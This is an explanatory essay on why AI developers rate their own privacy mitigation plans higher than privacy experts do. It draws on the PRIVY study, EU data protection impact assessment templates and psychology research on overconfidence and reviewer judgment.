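# Why AI developers rate their own risk mitigations higher than outside experts do

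## How developers and privacy experts rated the same mitigation plans

People who build products with artificial intelligence (AI) often have to write down what could go wrong and how they plan to address it. A mitigation plan is a written proposal for making an identified risk less likely or less harmful. At the planning stage, raters have to judge a plan's quality without seeing it in use. A practitioner, or developer, designs or builds the product and does not specialize in the risk. A practitioner's score for their own plan is a self-rating. An expert rater specializes in the risk, and their score for a plan someone else wrote is an expert rating. The rating gap is the difference between self-ratings and expert ratings of the same plans.

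For AI products, the clearest evidence of this gap comes from privacy. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, CHI 2026) asked 24 practitioners to write plans for reducing privacy risks, then had 13 privacy experts judge the plans. The practitioners thought that most of their plans would deal with the risks. When the experts rated whether the same plans would do so, their average answer was a little below "slightly agree".

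### Privacy impact assessments

The plans in the study were part of a privacy impact assessment, a structured report on a product that handles personal data. The report's writer describes the product, identifies how it could harm people's privacy, and proposes ways to prevent or limit the harm. Privacy specialists normally write these reports, which takes them a lot of time.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to carry out one version of this exercise, a data protection impact assessment, when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, restated this rule in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) when it announced a standard template for these assessments. The board put the template, *Template [2026] for Data Protection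 Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), out for public comment until 9 June 2026.

On that form, organisations normally rate their own measures. The organisation lists its protective measures, discusses the "appropriateness and effectiveness" of each, and marks each as planned, partially implemented or implemented. It then estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the measures in place. In the guide to the form, *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), the EDPB reserves "implemented" for a measure that runs in the live product, with evidence that it works as intended. A planned measure exists only as an intention or a design, so any statement about its effectiveness is a forecast by the people who propose it.

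Afterwards, if the organisation has a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law, it adds the officer's opinion to the form and explains what it did in response. The sample assessment from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has a similar step. The regulator expects the officer to advise on the measures, and an organisation that overrules the advice must give its reasons. The organisation still makes the decision in both cases.

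The rating gap can affect whether a regulator reviews a plan. The EDPB's form has an organisation consult the regulator if it cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level and does not want to abandon the project. An organisation that overrates its own measures will find the residual risk acceptable and approve the project itself. The regulator may then never review the plan, unless national law requires a consultation anyway.

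Lee and two of the same co-authors, Jodi Forlizzi and Sauvik Das, had already studied how AI developers handle privacy. In interviews with 35 industry practitioners, published in 2024, Lee, Gao and colleagues found that few knew of the AI-specific privacy intrusions that researchers had documented. Privy, the tool in the CHI paper, is meant to help such practitioners write a decent first assessment without a specialist's help.

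### How the study worked

Lee and colleagues recruited the 24 practitioners through their own professional networks, 20 in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. All had designed or developed AI products for consumers. Seven were research scientists, five were software engineers, five were product designers, and the rest were user-experience researchers, machine learning engineers and security engineers. None was a privacy expert, but four called themselves knowledgeable about privacy, 15 claimed some knowledge, four claimed limited knowledge and one claimed none.

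The researchers supplied two product concepts: an AI meeting assistant and Dynamic Audience Selection, a social media feature in which an AI helps work out which contacts should see what a user shares. They also built two versions of Privy with the same sequence of steps. One used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that powers chatbots, to offer suggestions, and the other was a Google Docs worksheet with no AI assistance. They randomly assigned each practitioner one concept and one version, with six people in each of the four combinations.

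Each practitioner took part in a 90-minute Zoom session. They had 25 minutes to choose and describe the three privacy risks they thought most important to reduce, from a list of twelve types, and then 15 minutes to plan mitigations, or about five minutes per risk. They talked through their reasoning as they worked and rated their confidence in each plan. The 24 practitioners produced 72 plans, one for each risk.

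The LLM version gave much more direct help with risks than with mitigations. For each of the twelve types of risk, the model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) could generate an example of how the risk might arise in the practitioner's product. For mitigations, it provided only questions, such as how the product might let people limit or delete the data it collects. Lee and colleagues wanted practitioners to think up the measures themselves. The worksheet had fixed questions about how the design could make users more aware of a risk, more motivated to deal with it, and better able to do so.

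The 13 experts were privacy practitioners or researchers in industry or academia. The researchers running the study did not tell them which version of the tool was used for each report. Each expert reviewed four reports, which made 52 reviews of 24 reports, or slightly more than two per report. The experts rated their agreement with statements about each plan on a six-point Likert scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). A 3 meant "slightly disagree" and a 4 meant "slightly agree", so there was no neutral answer. The statements covered whether the plan addressed the risk, would give the product team a good starting point for discussion, suited the product, and was practical.

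### One product from description to plan

One example of what the raters reviewed is the meeting assistant, which Lee and colleagues describe as a feature that summarises meetings and follow-ups and has access to audio and video streams. A typical use is listing action items after a meeting. In Privy, the practitioner starts from a description like this one and thinks of ways people could use the product, including ways its makers did not intend. For each use, the practitioner names who would benefit or who might exploit it, then spells out what the AI must be able to do and what it needs to do it. To recognise action items, for instance, it might need access to the calendar and the device's microphone.

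The risks come from these details. One participant, P18, pointed out that "managers can misuse this tool" by checking how much each person spoke and drawing wrong conclusions about who was paying attention. The closest match on the list of twelve types is surveillance, which covers watching, listening to or recording what a person does. P18 also thought an assistant that tries to pick a good moment to interrupt someone might expose data on that person's location, breaks and mental load.

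Products of this kind are already on the market, and people have similar worries about them. In *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, Bussewitz (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the chief concern was where the data goes and how long it stays there. Some companies resell data from their notetaking tools or train AI models on confidential transcripts. Privacy advocates also fear that the tools create voiceprints, biometric profiles of a person's voice, without consent.

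One practitioner, P3, wanted the assistant to be "visible, obvious to all attendees", so that everyone in the meeting would know about the data collection. Another, P4, suggested "strong conditional access policies" to control which employees can reach stored data, a measure that would fit either product. Others wanted to collect less data or give users more control over what the AI does with it.

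These are sensible ideas, but two careful readers could still score them differently. A visible notice lets people object or watch what they say. It does little about the manager in P18's example, who gets the summary either way, and it doesn't limit how long a supplier keeps the recording. Access rules keep out employees who don't need the data, but the manager may well be among those who do. P18's risk and P3's notice come from different reports, so no expert scored them as a pair. But for every plan they read, the experts had to make a similar judgment about whether a reasonable measure would do enough to address the particular risk.

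### The two sets of ratings

The practitioners rated their strategies as effective for 56 of the 72 risks (78%), and for most of these they agreed or strongly agreed that the plan addressed the risk. The experts' average rating for effectiveness was 3.86 out of 6, between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree" and nearer to the latter. It is fairly clear that the practitioners rated the plans higher, but a percentage of plans can't be compared with an average score to measure by how much.

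The experts' average rating of 3.86 was lukewarm, but not a wholesale rejection, and they gave plenty of both high and low scores. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores spread around the average, was 1.47. Choosing among the six answers at random would give about 1.7. Part of the spread must reflect real differences between good and bad plans, and part may reflect differences between the experts, but the overall figure cannot separate the two.

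The experts rated the plans on four qualities and scored effectiveness lowest on average. They rated practicality slightly higher, and the plans' value as a conversation starter and fit to the product higher still. The averages below are on a scale of 1 to 6, with standard deviations in brackets.

| What the experts judged | All plans | LLM version | Template version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the identified risk | 3.86 (1.47) | 4.37 (1.25) | 3.35 (1.49) |
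| Useful conversation starter | 4.06 (1.47) | 4.69 (1.16) | 3.42 (1.50) |
| Specific to the product | 4.21 (1.53) | 4.96 (0.82) | 3.46 (1.70) |
| Practical | 3.92 (1.30) | 4.42 (1.10) | 3.42 (1.30) |

Experts rated plans made with the LLM version of the tool as much more effective than those made with the template version. The average effectiveness score was 4.37 with the LLM, on the "agree" side of the scale, and 3.35 with the template, closer to "slightly disagree". Lee and colleagues tested the difference with an ordinal logistic regression, a statistical method for ordered answers, and allowed for some experts scoring more generously than others. The coefficient for effectiveness was 1.76, which means the LLM version multiplied the odds of a plan scoring above any given point on the scale by nearly six. The difference was statistically significant, as it was for the other three qualities.

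The average of 3.86 is therefore a little misleading, because it combines a group of plans that the experts mildly liked with a group that they mildly disliked. The 78% also covers both versions, so it doesn't show whether practitioners' confidence differed in the same way. If the worksheet users were as sure of their plans as the LLM users were, the gap between practitioners and experts would come mostly from the worksheet plans. Practitioners did find the two versions about equally useful.

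The two groups were closer in their ratings of the risks themselves. The practitioners rated 55 of their 72 risks (76%) as highly relevant and 47 (65%) as highly severe. The experts' averages were 4.58 for relevance and 4.97 for severity, both well above their average for the effectiveness of the plans. Lee and colleagues also asked each expert to name the three most important types of risk for one of the products. The experts' 21 choices for the meeting assistant imply seven experts, and seven of those choices were surveillance, so every expert must have picked it. Nine of the 12 practitioners who worked on that product picked it too.

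The agreement was not complete, since four of the seven experts chose exclusion, the failure to give people notice and control over the use of their data, and only two of the 12 practitioners did. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. But on the whole the experts seem to have accepted the practitioners' account of what could go wrong more readily than their account of how to prevent it. This fits what some practitioners told the interviewers about mitigation, where the experts' scores were lowest. P16 wanted examples of how others had solved such problems, and P18 wanted to see how similar products on the market had dealt with them.

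Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether Privy helps people without privacy training write good assessments, and they conclude that it does. The rating gap plays a small part in their account. They describe the experts' view of the plans as "more nuanced" than the practitioners' own, and say practitioners need more support to produce measures that a team could act on at once. Shorter accounts of the work omit this qualification. In an abstract for a February 2026 policy conference, which also has *PRIVY* in its title, Lee, Yang and colleagues call the mitigation strategies "both effective and appropriate". In *Envisioning and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Consumer-Facing AI Product Concepts*, written for a talk in June, Lee (2026) says the experts rated the assessments "high quality", with "appropriate mitigations". That summary is fair for the plans from the LLM version but generous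 for the plans from the template, where all four averages fell below the middle of the scale.

### What the study leaves open

The paper reports the practitioners' confidence and the experts' ratings one after the other but does not test why they differ. Its statistical tests compare the two versions of the tool, not the two groups of raters, so the gap is an incidental observation, and the study's design gives no direct way to explain it. There is also less evidence than the number of plans suggests, because the 72 self-ratings come from 24 people. A few very confident or very modest participants could noticeably shift the total.

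The products were not the participants' own, either. Lee and colleagues chose this arrangement so that they could compare the two versions fairly, but they accept that people may think differently about risks in a product they are building themselves. It is hard to guess whether that would widen or narrow the gap. Developers know their own products far better than they can know one from a paragraph of description, so they might write plans that experts would rate more highly. But developers at work also have launch dates and reputations to protect. P7 said that reports like these would never reach the leadership if developers wrote them, because a developer "wouldn't want to get in trouble" for having missed something. The participants had no commercial stake in the meeting assistant, so such a stake can't explain their confidence.

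Fifteen minutes is also a short time to plan for three risks. A product team would normally revisit its plan several times and show it to colleagues, and the experts might have rated the result higher. But the short time alone does not explain the gap, because the practitioners knew how long they had spent and were confident anyway.

The most serious limit is that nobody observed whether any of the plans worked. The products were only concepts, so P3's notice could not be tried in a real meeting assistant with a real manager. The study therefore has no outcome test, which is a check of whether a mitigation works that does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The ratings show that the two groups differed, but not which group was more accurate. The experts' scores can't be treated as the correct answer because, although the experts know more about privacy, they were also predicting from a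 written plan.

That leaves three possible explanations for the gap, and more than one may be true. Developers may overrate their own plans, either because they lack the knowledge to see the weak points or because the plans are theirs. Experts may undervalue plans they did not write, for instance by marking down a short proposal for everything it leaves out. The rating method may also create the difference, since the two groups filled in different questionnaires.

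Choosing between these explanations takes evidence from outside the Privy study. That evidence should show whether the measures developers feel sure of work better, when someone checks, than the measures they doubt. It should also show whether experts agree with one another about the same plan and can predict what will work. If they can't, their lower scores are a poor standard for calling anyone overconfident. If the gap also appears among other developers and assessors who used different forms and scales, the wording of Privy's questionnaires could not have caused it there.

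## The explanation that developers overrate their own plans

If developers overrate their plans, the experts' lower scores are closer to the truth, and the plans would work less well than the developers expect. Developers could overrate their plans without being boastful or careless. Psychologists have found several common habits of judgment that raise people's opinion of their own work, and most of them could affect a developer who has just finished a mitigation plan. But nearly all of this research studied people doing quizzes, coursework or craft tasks, so applying it to mitigation plans is an inference.

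### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) points out that researchers use the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes they got five quiz questions right when they got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high among other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, such as by giving too narrow a range for an unknown number.

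A developer could make any of these errors about a notice that an AI is recording a meeting. They overestimate the notice if they expect it to prevent most misuse and it prevents little. They overplace it if they wrongly think it is better than what other developers would propose. They are overprecise if they feel almost certain that it will cut complaints by 40 to 50 per cent, even though forecasts they make with that much certainty are often wrong.

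In the Privy ratings, practitioners thought most of their plans effective, while experts were lukewarm. These ratings can only bear on overestimation, because the practitioners did not compare their plans with anyone else's or give a range of likely results. The practitioners' answers about effectiveness are also a little ambiguous, because someone who strongly agrees that a plan addresses a risk may think the plan is excellent or may be very sure that it is adequate. Moore and Healy make a similar complaint about studies that ask people how confident they are in a single answer, as roughly 74% of studies of overestimation do.

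To separate the three errors, Moore and Healy gave 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Six quizzes were easy, six were medium and six were hard. After each quiz, before learning their score, participants assigned a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10. They did the same for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned more for accurate estimates. In the table, overplacement is the lead people thought they had over the other person, minus their real lead.

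| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but ranked themselves too low against others, and on the easy ones they did the opposite. Overprecision, or being too sure that one's estimates are accurate, was more consistent. Participants were about 90% sure of ranges that contained the true score only 73% of the time, and 55% of the time when they guessed before seeing the quiz.

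Moore and Healy explain the first two errors without any appeal to vanity. People have only a rough impression of how they did, so they sensibly adjust it towards what they expected beforehand. In simple form:

estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × impression

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Before seeing a quiz, participants expected to score 5.36 on average. The formula gives their estimate of 1.50 on the hard quizzes if they gave that expectation a weight of about 0.17 and their impression was accurate. People know even less about how others did, so they rely more on the expectation when estimating others' scores, which is why they thought others had outscored them on the hard quizzes.

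If this carries over to mitigation plans, developers will overrate their plans on average whenever protecting privacy turns out to be harder than they expected. The gap should be widest for the risks that are hardest to reduce, and should shrink or even reverse for easy ones. Developers could also overrate a plan while believing a specialist would write a better one. That would fit the Privy participants, who were confident in their plans but still wanted more examples and training. Practice alone might not help much, because Moore and Healy's participants learned their real score after every quiz and were no better at estimating it by the end.

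### Optimism about one's own plans

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 34 days and took 55. Students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

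People seem to make this mistake because they picture how the work will go and leave out what might stop it. In another of the experiments, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment and wrote down their thoughts as they did so. About 94% mentioned their plans for completing it, but only 10% mentioned possible obstacles and 9% mentioned their past experience. Reminding students of their record hardly helped. Students who first described how close to the deadline they usually finished still predicted they would finish a day earlier than they did, compared with 1.3 days for students who got no reminder.

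The bias almost disappeared in a group of students who had to connect their past experience to the task. They worked out a likely finishing date from their own record, then wrote a story of how they might finish on that date, using problems they had met before. They finished before the predicted date about as often as after it, but the typical error in their predictions was no smaller.

A developer may write a mitigation plan in much the same frame of mind, imagining people who read the recording notice and speak up if they object, and overlooking those who click past it. If so, developers would be expected to lower their ratings after recalling how earlier notices fared and describing how this one might fail the same way. Applying the research to mitigation plans is a bigger step than it may appear, because the research is about how long work takes, not how well the result performs. *Backward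 planning*, a later paper on the same bias, reports that researchers have found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, but those findings also concern predictions of completion times.

Buehler and colleagues also tested what happens when someone else makes the forecast, which is the part of their work closest to the Privy study. They recruited 123 more students as observers and gave each one information about a student who had received no reminder in the assignment experiment. Each observer saw the deadline and the student's own prediction, along with the student's thoughts about the task, the student's record on similar work, or both.

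The students doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5. Between a third and three-fifths of the observers, depending on what they had read, wrote about problems that might come up, compared with a tenth of the students. So, like the privacy experts, people who read someone else's plan were less hopeful about it than its author was.

But the observers were not more accurate. They were too pessimistic by 1.7 days, and the students were too optimistic by 1.3. Counting errors in either direction, the observers missed by 2.7 days on average and the students by 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment is equally good evidence that people are too optimistic about their own plans and that outsiders are too pessimistic about them. The observers were fellow students with no special expertise, so the experiment can't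 show whether a specialist would have come closer.

### Attachment to one's own work

People may also rate a plan highly because they made it. In *The IKEA Effect*, a 2012 paper, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had people assemble storage boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets, then measured how much they would pay for the results. People offered about 23 cents for origami they had folded themselves, while others offered about 5 cents for the same pieces. Those other people offered about 27 cents for origami folded by experts, so the makers valued their own work almost as highly as others valued expert work.

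The makers also expected others to share their opinion. A developer with the same attachment would expect an expert to like the plan and would be surprised by a middling score. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish an object or took it apart again, so developers should overrate a plan less if they had to abandon it halfway.

Practitioners in the Privy study had a fair chance to become attached to their mitigation ideas. They thought of the ideas themselves, using a tool that Lee and colleagues designed to encourage a sense of ownership. One participant, P7, said of the ideas, "I came up with them". Another, P1, dismissed the tool's suggestion to "obtain consent" as something no designer should take credit for. This may show that people judge other people's ideas more strictly than their own, or the suggestion may just have been poor.

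A direct test would have developers rate their own plan and an equally good one by a colleague, with the names removed. The Privy practitioners rated only their own, so the study can't separate attachment to one's own plan from a general tendency to rate generously. People can also value something they made without expecting it to work well, as when someone is fond of a wobbly box they built but won't put anything heavy in it. The origami bids show that people value a thing more when they have put effort into making it. Concluding that effort also raises a developer's forecast of how well a measure will protect people requires a further assumption.

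### Familiarity and the feeling of understanding

Confidence that comes from knowing one's own product well can't explain the Privy ratings, because the products were not the practitioners' own. Experts read the same short descriptions, so neither group had inside knowledge.

The practitioners did know broadly similar products. P24 drew on experience of using social media, and P5 had Meta's privacy centre in mind as a model. This may have made some measures feel tried and tested. But experts would probably have known such products too, so this familiarity doesn't obviously explain why the groups differed.

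Unlike the experts, the practitioners knew the thinking behind each plan. Someone who proposes "strong conditional access policies" may have a fairly clear picture of who gets access and who checks the logs. When they reread the plan, they can fill in those details, often without noticing that they never wrote them down. An expert has only the written words. Practitioners' familiarity with their own plans could therefore cause the gap even when the product is new to everyone.

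Familiarity can also make people think they understand how something works when they don't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first study, 16 graduate students rated how well they understood devices such as zips and locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, apparently because the students realized how much they didn't know when they tried to explain the devices.

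Ratings fell much less for some other kinds of knowledge, including facts and procedures, which people seem to judge more accurately. A mitigation plan involves both a procedure and a mechanism. Most software developers know the procedure for adding a notice to a meeting. For the notice to stop a manager from misusing the summary, people have to see it, understand what the summary could reveal, feel able to object to their manager, and succeed when they do. A developer could be right to feel confident about building the notice and then extend that confidence to whether it will work.

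This explanation predicts that developers will lower their ratings if they have to write out each step between a measure and the reduced risk. The Privy practitioners did some explaining as they thought aloud, but the tool's questions prompted them for measures and didn't require them to work out how a measure might fail. Their high ratings afterward are slight evidence against the idea that any kind of reflection lowers confidence, but they don't test the effect of explaining a mechanism.

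### Low skill and poor self-insight

The best-known argument of this kind comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), in which Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice that they lack it. They tested students on logic, grammar and humour and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with others. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. In one experiment, weak scorers lowered their estimates after training in logic, which suggests that they had needed the skill to see their mistakes.

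The humour test is fairly similar to the Privy study. There is no objective measure of how funny a joke is, so Kruger and Dunning had professional comedians rate the jokes and counted students as skilled if their ratings agreed with the comedians'. Someone who doesn't know how a privacy measure usually fails could similarly write a weak plan and then miss its weak points when rereading it.

If so, the practitioners who knew least about privacy should have overrated their plans the most. Lee and colleagues don't break down the ratings by knowledge, and doing so could hardly have settled the question, because only five of the 24 practitioners said they had limited or no knowledge. Researchers with a larger sample would still have to answer an objection to Kruger and Dunning's original results.

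In 2002, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* that two simpler facts would produce the same pattern. One is that most people think they are somewhat better than average. The other is regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly related, people with extreme scores on one tend to have less extreme scores on the other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and that the correlation between their real and estimated percentiles is only 0.3. If the real and estimated percentiles have the same spread, someone who is really at the 12th percentile will place themselves at about 65 + 0.3 × (12 − 50), or the 54th. Someone at the 88th will estimate about the 76th. The weak performer is 42 points too high and the strong one 12 points too low, although both have the same self-insight in this example.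 If people placed themselves at the 50th percentile on average, both errors would be 27 points, in opposite directions.

Krueger and Mueller ran their own version of the study and found that the lopsided pattern went away once they corrected for either regression or the better-than-average tendency. They also found no evidence that differences in self-insight were responsible. For *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the self-rated intelligence of 929 people with their scores on a reasoning test. If low scorers had less self-insight, their self-ratings should have been more scattered than other people's, or the relation between ratings and scores should have been weaker at the low end. Gignac and Zajenkowski found almost no sign of either.

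The regression objection weakens the claim that the least skilled are especially blind to their mistakes. But regression is this strong only when self-ratings are a poor guide to performance, so the objection doesn't show that people judge themselves well. Regression also doesn't explain the average gap between practitioners and experts, because it makes weak performers look overconfident and strong ones underconfident, and those errors roughly cancel out across a whole group. The average gap requires something that raises self-ratings generally, such as the better-than-average tendency or a task that is harder than people expected.

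For the same reason, the gap between practitioners' and experts' ratings would be widest for the plans that experts scored lowest, whether or not weak planners lack insight, so a wide gap there isn't evidence that they do. Comparing the two versions of Privy avoids this problem, because practitioners were randomly assigned a version and the experts thought the plans from the AI version were much better. If practitioners could sense the quality of their plans, those with the AI version should have been more confident.

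There are no separate confidence figures for the two versions, so the closest evidence is practitioners' ratings of how useful the tool was for planning mitigations. They rated the AI version slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). This hints that practitioners didn't notice a difference in quality that was plain to the experts, but the evidence is weak because each practitioner used only one version and had nothing to compare it with. A better comparison would test outcomes, as researchers can do by running security tests on code that its developers have already assessed.

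### Working without a reliable check

Developers' working conditions could have the same effect as these habits of judgment. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, which use software tools and carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. The developers ranked five risks relevant to their own product. They also mapped out the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, and the measures against each.

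Ten of the 35 said they had trouble assessing risks. Some had no agreed right answers to test an agent against, or couldn't get enough realistic examples from their clients. Others doubted that standard tests would reflect live use. A developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Without good assessments, the teams had trouble knowing which measures they needed and whether the ones they had were enough.

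In Moore and Healy's model, people rely more on what they expected when their impression of success is unreliable, as it is here. A team that expects a standard safeguard to work will keep thinking so until something clearly goes wrong. Teams should then overrate their plans most where they get the least feedback, and better tests should reduce the overrating even if the developers' personalities and skills stay the same.

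Trust in components may make this worse. Fourteen developers judged how ready they were for a risk partly by their confidence in the underlying model, tools and design, and they tended to give a risk lower priority when they trusted those parts. One worried less about an agent making errors when it calls software functions, because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". Lee and colleagues say this trust rested on the evidence the developers had, and it may well be justified. But a team is less likely to look for faults in something it trusts, so misplaced trust will tend to last.

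In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) asked 25 developers in Europe to rank five kinds of AI privacy risk by urgency. Some reasoned similarly, ranking a risk lower because they thought solutions already existed. One ranked data management last partly because "we do know how to do data governance", while two others named it among the hardest risks to address. All three may have been right about their own companies, but the disagreement shows that developers don't share a standard for when a problem counts as solved.

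Some of the IBM developers, however, gave a risk higher priority because they didn't fully understand how to reduce it. One put leaks of confidential data near the top for this reason. These developers distinguished measures they trusted from ones they didn't, more than one would expect if developers overrated their own plans.

### Developers who doubt their own work

Practitioners express similar doubts in other interviews. *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (2024), by Lee, Gao and colleagues, reports interviews with 35 practitioners at 25 companies. Its title quotes a lead designer who had "no visibility into what other people are doing in the space" and so had nothing to compare the team's work with.

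Lee and colleagues report that only three of the 35 interviewees found it hard to evaluate how well their privacy practices worked, so the paper's title makes this doubt sound more common than it was in the interviews. Others may have had the same doubt without mentioning it, since the interviewers did not ask everyone for a rating. Nine of the 35 had trouble working out what privacy rules required of their particular product.

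The same interviews also contain some support for this explanation. Five practitioners had used informal risk assessments to argue that a feature needed little attention to privacy. A data scientist who worked on recommendations, for example, said that privacy rarely came up because so much of the work built on an existing product. Lee and colleagues warn that people without privacy training can underestimate risks this way, because even a small extension of an old product may use personal data for a new purpose. However, a developer could underestimate how serious a risk is and still judge a mitigation plan accurately.

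Many of the European developers also felt unprepared. One said, "We are not future-ready," and doubted that anyone was. The developers recognised most of the 19 protective techniques that Klymenko and colleagues showed them, but often avoided saying which were least effective. Klymenko and colleagues suggest that developers may know of these techniques without being able to judge how well they work.

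Developers can have these general doubts and still overrate a particular plan. Buehler and colleagues stress that people who commit the planning fallacy are realistic about the past but optimistic about the current task. Students in one of their classroom surveys said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, and people with that kind of record still make hopeful predictions about the next one. Similarly, a developer could believe that the industry, including their own company, handles privacy badly and still trust the plan they have just written.

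Some of the IBM developers acknowledged weaknesses in specific measures on their own products, which is harder to explain away. Six admitted that their controls reduced a risk without removing it. One developer called the disclaimer on their team's agent "a crappy solution" that amounted to giving up. Another said that a checking system was not yet trained well enough to be reliable. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on AI models and could fail in the same ways as the agent.

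Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on reducing risks in AI agents, all from one company, so these were not typical developers. Most had also dealt with measures in real products, not just in written plans, while the Privy practitioners had spent 15 minutes on a hypothetical product. Developers may well overrate a measure most while it is still an idea and become more critical once they have to make it work. The interviews can't confirm this, because nobody asked the IBM developers to rate their measures both before and after building them.

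## The explanation that experts undervalue plans they did not write

The gap in the Privy ratings could also come from experts undervaluing the plans. Developers know the thinking behind their own plans, while experts see only a few lines of text. If those lines describe a good plan badly, the developer's score may be more accurate, because the expert is partly rating the writing. Specialists may also demand more of a measure before they call it effective, and some reviewers may criticize to look clever.

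Most of the evidence for these habits comes from research papers, grant proposals and circus acts, so applying it to mitigation plans is again an inference.

### What the author knows and the reader doesn't

Dynamic Audience Selection, one of the two product concepts in the Privy study, lets people choose who sees a post by typing instructions such as "+friends in music groups, -relatives". One practitioner, P8, worried that some relatives would see the post anyway, and suggested showing users a sample of the contacts the feature had included or left out, to "encourage users to think twice, review their choices". A one-line version of that measure might read "Show users sample contacts before they post."

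An expert could reasonably give that line a 3 out of 6. But its author may have already decided several things that aren't in it:

- whether the sample is random or consists of the contacts the AI is least sure about
- whether the post waits until the user confirms the audience
- whether a correction carries over to later posts
- why users see a sample and not the full list, which many would scroll past
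- which other measures in the plan deal with any relatives who slip through.

Whether the measure works could depend entirely on how the sample is chosen. Suppose the AI selects 200 contacts for a post, including three relatives it should have left out. A random sample of ten has only about a 14% chance of including any of the three. A sample of the ten contacts the AI was unsure about would catch them far more often, if the AI's doubts are a decent guide to its mistakes. If the author meant the doubtful cases and the expert pictured a random sample, their ratings could differ and both be right, because they would be rating different measures.

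The Privy practitioners said more in their interviews than they wrote in their reports, since the interviewers asked how they had arrived at their measures and why they felt confident. But the products were hypothetical, so what the practitioners left out of the reports was mostly their intentions. A developer assessing a real product would also know facts about it, such as what the system already logs or which safeguard users ignored last year. Unwritten knowledge should therefore matter more in real assessments than it did in the study.

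Academic publishing offers some evidence that authors know things about their work that reviewers miss. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had sent several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank them by quality. The 1,342 who did so had not yet seen any reviews. Su and colleagues then counted citations over 16 months. Among authors with several accepted papers, the papers they had ranked first averaged 27.4 citations and those they had ranked last averaged 13.8. When the same authors' papers were sorted by reviewers' final scores instead, the highest-scored averaged 25.6 and the lowest-scored 17.6, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

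A few very successful papers account for much of that advantage. The median accepted paper had eight citations if its author ranked it first and six if its author ranked it last. Citations also measure influence, which is not quite the same as quality. But authors still seem to have known something that reviewers did not, even though the reviewers had whole papers to read. An expert with one line about sample contacts has much less information than those reviewers had.

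People can know which of their papers is best and still overrate all of them. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, to estimate the chance that each of their papers would be accepted. The median estimate was 70%, even though the question included the usual acceptance rate of about 21%. The conference accepted about 26%. The practitioners' confidence in 78% of their Privy plans is more like these estimates than like a ranking, so it could be inflated even if they knew which of their plans was strongest.

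Rastogi and colleagues also compared co-authors, who presumably share much of the unwritten knowledge about a paper. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time, roughly as often as authors' rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions. So people who share inside knowledge can still reach different verdicts, and a developer's colleague might rate the plan differently too.

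### A stricter standard for "effective"

Even if an expert and a developer both knew every detail of a plan and agreed on what it would do, they could disagree about whether reducing a risk is enough to count as effective. If the AI showed one post in ten to a relative by mistake, and the sample of contacts cut this to one in thirty, a developer could fairly call the plan effective because it prevents two-thirds of the mistakes. A privacy specialist might think of someone hiding an illness from their family and conclude that the plan doesn't address the risk.

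Developers have a practical reason to settle for reducing a risk rather than eliminating it. P7 said that Dynamic Audience Selection needs data about people's contacts and interactions to form groups. If users defined the groups themselves to avoid the risk, P7 didn't think they would need the product. Someone who has to ship the feature can't easily adopt a standard that rules it out, but an outside expert can. The experts' statement, that the plan "is effective in addressing this risk", could mean either that the plan reduces the risk or that it eliminates it.

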